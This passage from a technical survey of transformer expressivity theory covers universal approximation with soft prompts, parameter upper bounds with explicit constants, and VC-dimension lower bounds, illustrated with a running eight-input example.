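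Without positional encodings, a transformer gives the same output at every position of a sequence of four identical tokens. Every token has the same value vector, and the softmax weights add up to one, so each position receives that same vector whatever the scores are. The feed-forward layer treats all four positions alike, and so does every later block. If the target is the continuous function that outputs 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, the network's error is therefore at least 0.5 at some position.

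This argument rules out a small uniform error but not a small average error, because the set of sequences of identical tokens has zero volume. The argument also applies to rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys but not the values. A special token at the start of every sequence avoids the problem, since the attention weight on that token can differ from one position to the next. Luo and colleagues restored universality by modifying the architecture.

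Sparse attention can supply information about position. Without positional encoding, reordering a sparse network's inputs is guaranteed to reorder its outputs in the same way only if the change leaves its graph of connections the same. Large random graphs almost never have such a reordering. Cheng and colleagues conclude that networks with most sparse patterns can approximate any continuous target without positional encoding.

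### Frozen weights and a free prompt

In the theorems so far, the weights depend on the target. In results on prompting, the weights are fixed first, and a prompt is then chosen for each target and permitted error. The prompt is a list of T vectors placed before the input. Researchers call it a soft prompt because the vectors can contain any real numbers and need not match any word.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that one frozen transformer can approximate any continuous function when prefix vectors steer its attention layers. Abbasi and Hooshmand note that this transformer needs a single attention head and a depth proportional to the sequence length. The prefix can be very long. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives its length as ε^(−O(d₀²)) for Lipschitz targets, so the exponent is on the order of 64 when d₀ = 8.

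Nakada and colleagues need far fewer prompt vectors for smooth targets. Their prompt contains the weights of another network, which a fixed seven-layer transformer runs. A weight matrix of rank r is a sum of r products of a column and a row, so 2r prompt vectors can hold it. The transformer multiplies the input by this matrix, applies a ReLU and appends the result to the sequence as a new token, which becomes the input to the encoded network's next layer. Running a network of L layers therefore takes L generated tokens. The transformer's attention applies a ReLU to each score instead of the standard softmax.

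For targets with α derivatives, a prompt of length Õ(ε^(−d₀/(2α))) is enough. In the running example this is about 10⁴ vectors, ignoring constants, but the constants are huge. Each vector must have at least 1 + 17·α^(d₀+1)·3^d₀·d₀ entries, which is 892,297 when α = 1 and d₀ = 8, not counting the positional part. The error bound applies only when the prompt length T is at least 2d(108α² + 3d₀), or about 236 million vectors.

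With a specially designed activation function in the first layer, a prompt of fixed length is enough to approximate every continuous target to within any ε. For d₀ = 8, that length is 117,504 vectors. As with the fixed-size network of Li and colleagues, the length can stay fixed because the theorem allows the entries to be any real numbers, with no limit on their size or precision.

The construction also fails when a random number of random vectors follows the prompt. The expected error on the worst-case target then stays above a fixed constant, no matter how long the prompt is.

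Both results rely on specially chosen weights, which training may never produce. Hsu and Lai removed this requirement in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. Their network is one softmax attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward layer, and its weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution and then frozen. With probability one, this network can approximate every Hölder function on a bounded domain, given the right prompt.

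Each prompt vector stores one sample of the target, a point xᵢ together with the target's value yᵢ there. For a new input x, the network should return a weighted average of the yᵢ, in which nearby samples count most:

output = Σ yᵢ·exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)) / Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²))

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard statistical method from 1964, and σ sets how near a sample must be to count. The formula is a softmax. As with Hu and colleagues' anchors, the |x|² term cancels and the rest of each exponent is linear in x. The prompt vector for sample i must therefore produce the right score for every x and the right value yᵢ, which gives d₀ + 2 linear equations, or ten in the running example. The vector has d entries, so there are enough unknowns if d is at least d₀ + 2, and random weight matrices then make the equations solvable with probability one.

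### Prompt length, prompt norm and hidden dimension

A more accurate average needs a smaller σ, so that distant samples do not blur the result. Each small neighborhood must still contain samples, which makes the prompt longer. The scores have to fall off more steeply as well, so the prompt vectors grow in proportion to 1/σ². Hsu and Lai choose σ = T^(−1/(2α + k)), where k is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. This gives

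mean squared error = Õ(T^(−2α/(2α + k))) and length of each prompt vector = O(T^(2/(2α + k))).

For a typical error of 0.1, or a mean squared error of 0.01, T is about 10¹⁰ when α = 1 and k = 8, and the prompt vectors have length of order 100. Both figures ignore constants, and the error bound also contains the factor (log T)¹³, which is about 5 × 10¹⁷ for this T. The rate is slower than it would be for exact samples because the bound allows for noisy ones.

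The second formula depends on the hidden dimension d, the number of entries per vector. A wider random network spreads the equations over more entries, so shorter vectors can satisfy them. If only the attention weights are random, the length is divided by √d, down to a constant. If the embedding and output layers are random too, it is divided by d, but the input also attends to itself, and this unwanted term grows rapidly with d. The prompt must outweigh it, which adds about √d to the length of each vector. Widening the network therefore shortens the prompt vectors at first and then lengthens them. Hsu and Lai found the same U-shaped curve in their experiments.

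They also tried to find prompts by training, with inputs on an ordinary sphere and d = 256. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts did slightly better than the calculated ones, so the construction is probably not the most efficient. In the fully random network, the calculated prompts still worked, but training did not produce useful ones, probably because the attention scores were too large for gradient descent.

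### Prompts made of words

People usually prompt language models with text, so each prompt vector comes from a finite vocabulary. In *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Ma, Xu and Cai studied a single frozen attention layer that is universal when the prompt vectors can be chosen freely. They proved that the layer is no longer universal when the vectors must come from a finite vocabulary and there is no positional encoding, even if the prompt can be arbitrarily long.

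The reason is easiest to see with one input number and a ReLU in place of softmax. Each word in the prompt adds a fixed function of the input with at most one corner. Repeating the word makes that function steeper without moving the corner. The output therefore has at most one corner per word in the vocabulary, and the possible locations are fixed, so no prompt can closely approximate a target that oscillates between them. Softmax needs a different proof because it divides by a sum that also depends on the prompt. That proof limits how many times the output can cross zero, and the limit does not depend on the prompt's length.

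An absolute positional encoding can restore universality, because the same word then has a different vector in each position. To supply a vector the target requires, the proof pads the prompt with filler words that contribute nothing until it reaches a position where some word plus its encoding is close enough to that vector. This works if the sums of words and encodings come arbitrarily close to every vector that might be needed. For a ReLU, they only need to do so for vectors with entries between −1 and 1. The proof does not bound the length of the filler, and Ma and colleagues did not extend the result to softmax.

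### What this means for deployed models

Even together, these theorems do not prove that the right prompt can make a deployed language model do anything. Such a model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, from a finite vocabulary, so it has finitely many prompts and cannot be universal in the strict sense.

A counting argument limits how much a text prompt can specify. The 10⁸ grid cells of the running example can be labeled yes or no in 2^(10⁸) ways, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, prompts of T words can select at most 100,000^T functions. To cover every labeling, T must be at least 10⁸/log₂(100,000), or about six million words. This holds for any frozen model, regardless of its size or training. The limit applies to arbitrary tables, though, and most behavior that people care about is far from arbitrary. A short request can make a model write a particular kind of program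 because training has already supplied nearly all the information, but none of these theorems describes what training supplies.

The theorems with free vectors apply to someone who can insert vectors directly into the network, but not to someone who can send only text. A person who can insert vectors can often change the weights too. Hsu and Lai's construction works for any one-layer attention network whose weight matrices satisfy a mild rank condition, whether the weights are random or trained. They have not extended it to networks with several layers, feed-forward layers, residual connections, causal masking or layer normalization, all of which deployed models have. They add that such components might not always help when the weights are frozen.

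The impossibility theorem of Ma and colleagues has similar limits. It covers one-layer transformers without positional encoding, so it does not rule out any behavior for deep transformers with positional encoding.

Nakada and colleagues compared their theory with commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 answered 82.5% correctly when its prompt contained long worked examples and 78% when the examples were short. The higher score with longer examples fits their result that longer prompts can express more functions. But longer examples also contain more worked steps for a trained model to follow, so the difference is weak evidence that the model uses the prompt as the theorem describes.

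## How many parameters are enough to reach a given error?

Yun and colleagues' proof gives the size of the network in terms of the cell width δ, but continuity of the target alone doesn't determine how small δ must be to reach error ε. A Hölder condition limits how much the target can change within a cell, so δ can be written as a formula in ε and the existence theorem becomes an upper bound on network size. He and colleagues derived such a bound for a transformer that keeps softmax, ReLU and all the residual connections.

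### From cell width to error

Suppose the target turns d₀ numbers between 0 and 1 into d₀ other numbers, and each output satisfies the Hölder condition with constant K. No point in a cell of side δ is farther than √d₀·δ from its corner, so each output changes by at most K·(√d₀·δ)^α within the cell. The proof measures the error as the length of the vector of all d₀ output errors, which adds a factor of √d₀:

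error within a cell ≤ √d₀ · K · (√d₀·δ)^α

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for δ gives

δ = ε^(1/α) · K^(−1/α) · d₀^(−(1+α)/(2α)).

Only the first factor depends on ε. The grid has δ^(−d₀) cells, which is O(ε^(−d₀/α)), and a network that stores one output per cell needs a table of that length. Without the other two factors, the running example has M = 10 cells along each side and 10⁸ in all. Ignoring those factors makes the construction easier to follow, but they are much larger than they look.

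### Two feed-forward stacks and one attention layer

As in the first proof, ReLU layers cannot round an input abruptly, so the grid leaves a narrow gap of width δ* between neighboring cells. The network may return a wrong value for an input in one of these gaps.

The first stack rounds the input as Yun and colleagues' layers do, except that a positional encoding first gives each position its own range, so each layer handles one row, one position and one cell. This takes d₀M layers, or 80 in the running example, with three ReLU units each.

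One single-head softmax attention layer then gives each token a code that depends on its whole sequence. This is Kajitsuka and Sato's contextual mapping.

The second stack looks up the output, with two layers for every token of every grid sequence. Residual connections complicate this step because a layer can only add to its input. Suppose that d = 2, that all code entries lie between 0 and 10, and that the current pair of layers handles the code (3, 5). The first layer adds a label of 20 to each entry that matches, so a token with code (3, 5) becomes (23, 25), while a token with code (3, 7) becomes (23, 7). The second layer sums each token's entries, which gives 48 and 30. A token with only one label sums to at most 40, so a threshold at 40 identifies the matching token. The layer adds the stored output to that token, subtracts its code and labels, and removes the stray label from the other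 token. It also adds a constant that moves the finished token out of the range of the codes, so that later layers leave it unchanged. A final layer subtracts the constant.

The lookup has 2n·M^d₀ + 1 layers, and the whole network has d₀M + 2n·M^d₀ + 2 blocks. For M = 10 that is 800,000,082 blocks, and all but 81 belong to the lookup. Every block contains an attention layer, but only one of these layers has any effect. With eight hidden units per block, the network has about 40 billion parameters.

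He and colleagues conclude that O(ε^(−d₀/α)) blocks are enough for an average error of ε with p = 2. They also prove a lower bound with an exponent a quarter as large.

Their treatment of the gaps contains a repairable mistake. They give the volume of inputs that the rounding can spoil as (1 − Mδ)^d₀, which is the volume of inputs with every entry in a gap. But a single entry in a gap is enough to cause an error, so the correct volume is 1 − (Mδ)^d₀. In the running example, the gap width that the proof permits would leave almost 40% of inputs with at least one entry in a gap. Much narrower gaps solve the problem. Narrower gaps require steeper ramps and so larger weights, but no additional cells, so the bound on the number of blocks still holds.

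The theorem also omits layer normalization. He and colleagues describe their model as "standard yet mathematically simplified" and argue that rescaling the neighboring weights can absorb the effect of normalization. But layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so fixed weights cannot cancel it in general.

### Using attention only to add

The lookup stack is deep because each block is narrow. He et al. show that one can trade depth for width, down to a depth of six, as long as depth times width stays O(ε^(−d₀/α)). That product measures the number of hidden units rather than parameters. Their wide version gives each group of units its own copy of the input, so the number of entries in a full weight matrix grows as the square of the width, though nearly all of them are zero.

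Another approach gives shallow networks directly. It starts from Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem, now called the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, that every continuous function of many variables can be written using only one-variable functions and addition. Attention can add across tokens, and feed-forward layers can compute the one-variable functions.

*Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the theorem that interleaves digits. Suppose two tokens hold 0.625 and 0.375, which are 0.101 and 0.011 in binary. The first token writes its digits into the odd places of a base-three number, with 2 in place of 1, and gets 0.200020. The second uses the even places and gets 0.000202. The sum is 0.200222, which determines both inputs. An attention layer with equal scores returns the average of the two numbers, which is half their sum, so the target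 becomes a function of one number.

That function is much rougher than the original target, since nearby inputs can have very different digits. The number of table entries therefore stays the same, but the codes are far easier to tell apart than those of a softmax contextual mapping. With four binary digits for each of eight inputs, there are 16 cells per side, and any two of the resulting sums differ by at least 10⁻¹⁵.

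*Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai et al., 2025), a second paper from the same group, also uses attention only for averaging. Its construction needs two blocks, one head of size one, and a feed-forward layer whose width is 5n times the number of cells. Because the token dimension does not grow, the number of parameters is proportional to the width, and O(ε^(−d₀/α)) parameters are enough. He et al. list this result among those for networks without residual connections in the feed-forward layers, but Jiao, Lai et al. include these connections in their definition, so a bound for the standard block already existed in April 2025.

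It also covers uniform error, which requires correct outputs for inputs in the gaps. The construction evaluates the network at x and at points slightly to its left and right, then keeps the middle of the three values. If the gaps are narrow and far enough apart, at most one of the three points lies in a gap. For example, if the outputs are 0.31, 0.97 and 0.33, the middle value is 0.33, so the bad output of 0.97 is discarded. This step is repeated for each of the d₀ inputs, so the network contains 3^d₀ shifted copies, or 6,561 in the running example. Two extra blocks per input bring the depth to 18.

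### Soft cells and smoother targets

In *Learning Theory of Transformers*, Shi and Liao (2026) avoid gaps by scattering centers over the cube and outputting a weighted average of the target's values at those centers. Hsu and Lai used the same average but stored the sampled values in a prompt, whereas here the network's weights produce them. Distant centers get almost no weight, and the target's values at nearby centers are close to its value at the input, so the error is small at every input. Two blocks without residual connections are enough.

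The network is shallow. It puts all d₀ input numbers into the first token and appends one padding token per center, so its input is not a sequence in the usual sense. The first block has slightly more heads than there are tokens. Greater accuracy requires more centers, and therefore more tokens and heads, but the total is still O(ε^(−d₀/α)) parameters.

None of these constructions achieves a better rate when α exceeds 1, because each stores a single value per cell or center. Within a cell, a polynomial fits a smooth function better than a constant does. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (Lai and Sun, 2026) extends the rate ε^(−d₀/α) to every positive α, for both average and uniform error. In the running example, raising α from 1 to 2 reduces the leading term from 10⁸ to 10⁴.

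The polynomials also increase the number of heads. If the target has s continuous derivatives, the formula for the number of heads contains the binomial coefficient C(s + d₀ − 1, d₀ − 1), which counts the monomials of degree s in d₀ variables. With eight inputs, the coefficient is 1 for s = 0, 8 for s = 1 and 3,432 for s = 7. Despite the title, the feed-forward blocks in this paper are several layers deep and have no residual connections.

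### Changing the activation function

Of these papers, only *Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality*, by Jiao and colleagues, removes d₀ from the exponent. It allows the feed-forward layers to use the floor function, which rounds a number down to an integer, alongside ReLU. The largest version then needs O(ε^(−4/α)·log³(1/ε)) parameters, and the error is uniform. The number of inputs still affects the depth and width, but only as a multiplier.

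With all constants included, a target with values between 0 and 1 in the running example requires a feed-forward block of 54 layers and width 8,020, which has about 3.3 billion parameters. For 28 tokens of 28 numbers each, the same formulas give about 3 × 10¹⁵ parameters. A grid over those 784 inputs has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and a table with an entry for each cell has far more entries than the network has weights. The network therefore stores the table in the digits of its weights and reads them out with the floor function. If the layers may also use certain more exotic functions, the width need not depend on ε, and the depth grows only like log(1/ε).

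These networks differ from ordinary transformers in three ways besides their depth. They use the floor function, whose gradient, like that of the threshold units of the staircase, is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent gets no information from it. Their feed-forward blocks have no residual connections. Their biases can also vary by position, whereas a standard feed-forward layer uses the same biases for every token. The result therefore concerns what a transformer-like network could represent with a different activation function, and gives no reason to think that a ReLU transformer avoids the curse of dimensionality.

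| Construction | Departure from the standard block, apart from layer normalization | Targets | Error | Size that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | None | α ≤ 1 | Average | O(ε^(−d₀/α)) blocks of fixed width |
| Jiao and colleagues, *Approximation Bounds* | None | α ≤ 1 | Average or uniform | O(ε^(−d₀/α)) parameters at fixed depth |
| Shi and Liao | No residual connections; padding tokens | α ≤ 1 | Uniform | O(ε^(−d₀/α)) parameters in two blocks |
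| Lai and Sun | Deep feed-forward blocks without residual connections | Any α > 0 | Average or uniform | O(ε^(−d₀/α)) parameters |
| Hu and colleagues | No feed-forward layers; a linear map mixes the tokens first | Continuous | As in the ReLU network it imitates | The ReLU network's size, multiplied by the anchors or heads per unit |
| Jiao and colleagues, *Transformers Can Overcome* | Floor function; no feed-forward residuals; biases that vary by position | α ≤ 1 | Uniform | O(ε^(−4/α)·log³(1/ε)) parameters |

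Jiao and colleagues note that the exponent d₀/α is also the best known for feed-forward and recurrent networks of fixed depth. So the bound provides no evidence that transformers need fewer parameters than those networks.

### What the exponent does

With eight inputs and α = 1, halving the error multiplies the size by 2⁸ = 256, a large but conceivable increase. For a 28 × 28 grayscale image, which is tiny by current standards, d₀ is 784 and halving the error multiplies the size by 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

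The formula also gives the error guaranteed by a given number of parameters. Ignoring constants, W parameters guarantee an error of about W^(−α/d₀). The 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8 would guarantee an error of 0.028 for eight inputs and 0.964 for the image. A million times as many parameters would lower the error for the image only to 0.947. If the target's values lie between 0 and 1, a network that always outputs 0.5 has a better guarantee, since it is never off by more than 0.5. For 1,000 tokens of 8,192 numbers each, the guaranteed error is 0.999997.

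These figures are guarantees for the hardest function in the Hölder class, and a particular target may be far easier to approximate. They therefore do not show that large models approximate badly, but they do mean that this kind of theorem cannot explain why a model of any feasible size performs well on long inputs.

### Constants

Several papers give the factors hidden by the O(·) notation, so we can apply their formulas to the running example with K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

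The proof by He and colleagues reserves a quarter of the permitted error for variation within cells and the rest for the gaps and the network's other errors. The formula for δ then gives 320 cells per side instead of 10, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰ cells in total (320⁸). The hidden factor is (4K·d₀)^d₀, which here is 32⁸, or roughly a trillion.

In *Approximation Bounds*, Jiao and colleagues guarantee an error of 4d₀²K times the accuracy in their size formula. With d₀ = 8 and K = α = 1, that multiplier is 256, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 requires setting the accuracy in the formula to about 0.0004. The resulting width is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, times what the formula gives for an accuracy of 0.1. Shi and Liao's bound on the number of tokens includes a factor of d₀^(d₀/2)·(8K)^(d₀/α), which is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for the same values.

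| Construction | Error | Parameters for an error of 0.1, constants included |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, floor network | Uniform | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Shi and Liao (one output) | Uniform | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| He and colleagues | Average | 4 × 10²² |
| Jiao and colleagues, *Approximation Bounds* | Average | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Jiao and colleagues, *Approximation Bounds* | Uniform | 6 × 10³⁸ |

Four of the five rows come from bounds with the same leading term, 10⁸, but their parameter counts differ by eighteen orders of magnitude. The differences mostly reflect how carefully each proof treats its constants, so they are not a sound basis for ranking architectures. In the last two rows, going from average to uniform error multiplies the parameter count by about 1.5 billion, because the shifted copies enlarge the token dimension as well as the hidden width.

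For larger inputs, the constant hidden by the asymptotic notation can exceed the ε^(−d₀) factor. With 784 inputs, taking ε = 0.1 and K = 1 makes ε^(−d₀) equal to 10⁷⁸⁴ and the constant, (4K·d₀)^d₀, about 10²⁷⁴¹. A sharper proof would lower the constant, but the current published bound is the product of the two.

### Weight size

A parameter count doesn't show how large or how precise each parameter must be. He and colleagues criticize the first universality proof for its extremely large weights, but their own proof also uses enormous ones. Their attention layer separates the codes of different tokens by a distance of about e^(−1.5 × 10³⁸) for M = 10, according to their formula. That formula uses 4 × 10⁸ as the number of different tokens, but only 400 can occur in the grid, 100 at each of four positions. Correcting this raises the distance to about e^(−1.5 × 10¹⁴). The lookup has to distinguish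 codes that close together, so its weights include the reciprocal of this distance. Writing one such weight in binary takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ digits, or 27 terabytes.

The newer constructions are much more moderate. Lai and Sun bound the feed-forward weights for uniform error by a power of 1/ε, with an exponent of 50 in the running example, while the attention weights grow only like log(1/ε). At ε = 0.1, that power is 10⁵⁰, and a weight of that size needs about 166 binary digits. Shi and Liao's explicit bound comes to about 7 × 10³⁸, roughly twice the largest number in the usual 32-bit format, 3.4 × 10³⁸.

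### What counts as a parameter, and which targets

The papers also measure size differently. Shi and Liao count every entry of the weight matrices, while He and colleagues count blocks. Lai and Sun reach O(ε^(−d₀/α)) parameters with a feed-forward block whose width is of that order, which is possible only if most entries of its weight matrices are zero and are not counted. An ordinary dense network has to store those zeros too, so the real size of their construction may be closer to the square of the stated one.

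The last hidden choice is the class of target functions. Jiao and colleagues prove a companion bound for Sobolev functions, whose slope must be limited only on average, so it can be very steep in a few places. The exponent for average error is d₀, as for Lipschitz targets, but the constant is an unspecified function of d₀. For Hölder targets, the bounds of He and colleagues, of Shi and Liao and of *Approximation Bounds* contain K^(d₀/α). The bound for the floor network contains only K^(4/α), apart from logarithmic factors. Nobody knows α or K for a task such as answering questions in English. If an estimate of K is too low by a factor of two, a bound that contains K^(d₀/α) is too low by a factor of 10²³⁶ at α = 1 and 10⁴⁷² at α = 1/2 for the 784-pixel image.

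## How many parameters are unavoidable?

An upper bound requires only one good network for each target, but a lower bound has to rule out every network below a certain size, whatever its weights. Yun and colleagues' optimality argument failed to do this because it assumed that a network needs one parameter for each number it stores. A valid proof needs a quantity, defined for a whole family of networks, that stays small when the networks are small and must be large if the family can approximate every Hölder function. The usual choice is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

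### VC dimension

Each network defines a classifier that labels an input yes when the network's output is above zero and no otherwise. A family of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs yes or no, some member of the family gives exactly those labels. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

The family "yes if x > a" has one parameter, a. It shatters the single input 3, because a = 2 gives yes and a = 4 gives no. It cannot shatter 3 and 5 together, because any a that gives yes for 3 also gives yes for 5. The same is true of any other pair, so the VC dimension is 1. The family "yes if a < x < b" has two parameters and VC dimension 2. It cannot shatter three inputs, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

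The VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters, though. The family "yes if sin(πax) > 0" also has one parameter, but it shatters sets of any size. For example, a = 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875, labels the inputs 2, 4 and 8 no, yes, no, because the three sines are negative, positive and negative. The first three digits of a encode the labels, with 1 for no and 0 for yes, and a final 1 follows them. Each further power of 2 added to the inputs takes one more digit. A bound on VC dimension therefore has to depend on the operations a network performs as well as its number of parameters.

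### From approximation to labeling

He and colleagues adapt an argument that Shen and colleagues used for ReLU networks in 2022. They cut the cube [0,1]^d₀ into N = M^d₀ cells, with M per side. In each cell, they place a pyramid that is zero on the cell's boundary and rises linearly to a height of (1/(2M))^α/2 at the center. Each pyramid may point up or down, which gives 2^N different functions. The pyramids are shallow enough that all these functions satisfy the Hölder condition with K = 1.

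Suppose a family of networks can approximate every such function with a uniform error of at most ε, and that the pyramids are taller than ε. For any yes/no labeling of the N centers, one of these functions has pyramids that point up at the yes centers and down at the no centers. A network within ε of this function has the same sign as the function at every center, so it gives the chosen labels. The family therefore shatters the N centers, so its VC dimension is at least N.

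In one dimension, with α = 1 and ε = 0.1, two pyramids of height 0.125 fit, centered at 0.25 and 0.75. Each can point up or down, which gives four possible functions. If a network is within 0.1 of one of these functions, its output at each center has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 0.025.

More cells make the pyramids lower, so M can only grow to about ε^(−1/α) before they shrink below ε. Hence

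VC dimension ≥ a constant times ε^(−d₀/α).

This is the number of cells in the grid used in the upper bounds, which is 10⁸ in the running example, ignoring constants. VC dimension also explains why the specially designed activation function of Li and colleagues allows a network of fixed size to reach any accuracy. A family of networks that can do this must have infinite VC dimension, as the sine family does.

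The proof has a gap. The theorem of He and colleagues concerns average error, but the pyramid argument requires a bound on uniform error. The proof treats the two as equal for bounded functions, but a network can have a tiny average error and still be wrong at every center.

A counting argument seems to repair this. If we make the pyramids taller by a constant factor, a network with average error ε can have the wrong sign in only a few cells. We can then pick one point per cell, at the same relative position in each, so that at least half of the 2^N patterns have a network that gets 90% of the signs right at those points. Few patterns differ from any one labeling in at most 10% of the signs, so these networks must produce more than 2^(N/2) different labelings of the N points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma then implies that the VC dimension is at least about a tenth of N. The resulting lower bound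 has a worse constant but the same exponent.

### From labeling to size

The other half of the proof limits how many points a small network can shatter. He and colleagues take this limit from Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 textbook on neural network learning. If a classifier has W parameters and computes its answer in at most t steps, each an arithmetic operation, a comparison or an exponential, then

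VC dimension ≤ t² · W · (W + 19 log₂(9W)).

For a transformer of constant width on sequences of fixed length, each block adds a constant number of parameters and a constant number of steps. With L blocks, both t and W are proportional to L, so the VC dimension is at most a constant times L⁴. The two halves together give L⁴ ≥ constant · ε^(−d₀/α), or

L = Ω(ε^(−d₀/(4α))) blocks.

For the running example, the lower bound is of order 10² and the upper bound is of order 10⁸.

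He and colleagues state the result as a number of blocks at constant width, so the number of parameters is proportional to the number of blocks. Although they don't say so, the textbook formula implies the same exponent for parameters at any width, because each parameter is used in a limited number of steps when the sequence length is fixed.

Like the upper bounds, this result concerns the hardest function in the class, so it does not show that any practical task needs a network of this size.

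### Where the factor of 4 comes from

The fourth power comes from the exponentials in softmax. Proofs of this kind fix a set of inputs, cut the weight space wherever the network's output on one of them crosses zero, and bound the number of resulting pieces. The labels cannot change within a piece, so the number of labelings is at most the number of pieces. If the network uses only arithmetic and comparisons, the cuts follow polynomial equations, and a 1968 theorem by Warren keeps the number of pieces low. With exponentials, the proofs rely on a theorem by Khovanskii, whose bound on the number of pieces contains the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2), where q is the number of exponentials in the system of equations.

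The proof in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has to consider up to W equations at once, and each equation contains all the exponentials from one run of the network. So q is about W times the number of exponentials per run. The bound on VC dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces, and therefore with q². At constant width, W and the number of exponentials per run are both proportional to L, so q grows as L² and the bound as L⁴.

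No one has found a softmax transformer that comes close to the L⁴ limit. He and colleagues note that a transformer contains ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth, which can shatter on the order of L² points. No one has shown a higher number for softmax transformers of constant width, and pure ReLU networks of constant width cannot exceed it, up to logarithmic factors. The maximum for softmax therefore lies between L² and L⁴. Softmax over two scores is the logistic function, so the question includes an older one about sigmoid networks, where there is also still a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

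The L² examples also mean that even the best possible bound on VC dimension could not raise this method's lower bound above ε^(−d₀/(2α)) blocks, which is 10⁴ in the running example.

The same loose bound weakens He and colleagues' estimate of how much data a transformer needs. Their bound on the excess squared error shrinks as N^(−α/(2d₀+α)) for N training examples. With eight inputs and α = 1, halving this error bound takes 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as much data, compared with 32 times as much at the best rate for deep ReLU networks.

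### The lower bound with its constants

The figure of 10² ignores constants, and including them here eliminates the bound. At an error of 0.1, the pyramids of He and colleagues allow only two cells per side, or 256 centers in eight dimensions. Steeper pyramids with slope 1 would allow four cells per side, or 65,536 centers.

On the other side of the inequality, one of Yun and colleagues' 38-parameter blocks takes about 430 steps to process four tokens of two numbers each, so the textbook formula limits its VC dimension to about 1.4 billion. Since 256 is far below that limit, the theorem does not rule out a single block for the running example. It does so only when ε falls below about 0.015. At ε = 0.001, the theorem requires about 380 blocks, while the upper bound is of order 10²⁴.

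A single block of 38 parameters almost certainly can't approximate every Lipschitz function of eight numbers to within 0.1, but the theorem can't prove this.

### Can newer VC bounds narrow the gap?

In June 2026, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, determined the VC dimension of transformers with hard attention almost exactly. Hard attention is the hardmax of the first proof, with the weight divided equally among ties. For a network with L layers and W parameters on n tokens, the VC dimension is

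at most O(L·W·log(nW)), and for some architectures at least Ω(L·W·log(nW/L)).

The sequence length enters only through the logarithm. The upper bound works because hard attention and ReLU both involve discrete choices. For any fixed set of choices about which key in each pair scores higher and which ReLU units are active, the output is a polynomial in the weights, so Warren's theorem applies. The number of such choices is large, but the bound depends only on its logarithm.

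For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues built a network that looks up its labels in the input. If eight of nine tokens hold the eight possible strings of three labels, one attention step that selects the right token retrieves the labels for three inputs. The digits of a single weight can encode a different address for each layer, so each layer retrieves a new string. With about W such weights, L layers and n tokens, the network shatters on the order of L·W·log n inputs.

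Yang and colleagues do not discuss approximation error, but replacing the textbook formula in the argument above with their upper bound lets us infer how large a hard-attention transformer must be. At constant width, L·W is proportional to L², so the transformer needs about ε^(−d₀/(2α)) blocks, up to logarithmic factors. At fixed depth, L·W is proportional to W, so it needs about ε^(−d₀/α) parameters.

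This last figure matches the size of the fixed-depth network in Jiao and colleagues' *Approximation Bounds*. That network uses attention only for averaging, which hard attention also does when all scores are equal. So for shallow transformers with hard attention, the exponent seems settled.

The conclusion does not carry over to softmax. Softmax can imitate hard attention, but softmax networks may be able to shatter sets that hard-attention networks of the same size cannot. Yang and colleagues note that the exponential function makes their method fail for softmax, and that the best bound they know of still comes from the textbook theorem.

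Counting exponentials does suggest an improvement for some softmax networks. If a network has a fixed number of attention heads in total, however deep its feed-forward part is, the number of exponentials per run is constant, q is proportional to W, and the VC dimension grows only as W², up to logarithms. He and colleagues' network is of this kind, since only one of its attention layers has any effect.

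| Networks | VC dimension at most of order | Unavoidable size, up to logarithms | Running example, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, constant width (He and colleagues) | L⁴ | ε^(−d₀/(4α)) blocks | 10² |
| Softmax, fixed number of heads in total (inferred) | W² | ε^(−d₀/(2α)) parameters | 10⁴ |
| Hard attention, constant width (inferred from Yang and colleagues) | L² | ε^(−d₀/(2α)) blocks | 10⁴ |
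| Hard attention, fixed depth (inferred from Yang and colleagues) | W | ε^(−d₀/α) parameters | 10⁸ |

The upper bound for deep networks is probably too high as well, and the likely reason is that He et al.'s lookup stage uses two layers for every stored token. Kajitsuka and Sato's memorization network stores the same table with far fewer but more precise weights. If it can replace the lookup stage, the upper bound falls to about ε^(−d₀/(2α)), and the range for the running example shrinks from 10²–10⁸ to 10²–10⁴. He et al. attribute part of the gap to the lookup stage's inability to exploit a smoothness α above 1, but that can't be the reason, because both of their bounds assume α ≤ 1.

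Two other recent results leave this range unchanged. Dooley and colleagues prove that a softmax transformer of fixed size has VC dimension O(n⁴) in the sequence length, even with layer normalization, but they do not work out how the bound depends on depth or the number of parameters. The VC argument fails when the input is an infinitely long history. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves that a shallow network of fixed size has infinite VC dimension on such inputs, even with its attention and output weights between −1 and 1, so it counts the bits needed to describe a network instead.

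### Too few attention heads

He and colleagues derive their lower bound from a class of targets so large that some must be hard to approximate. In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) showed that some targets that one transformer approximates easily require very many parameters in a transformer with fewer heads.

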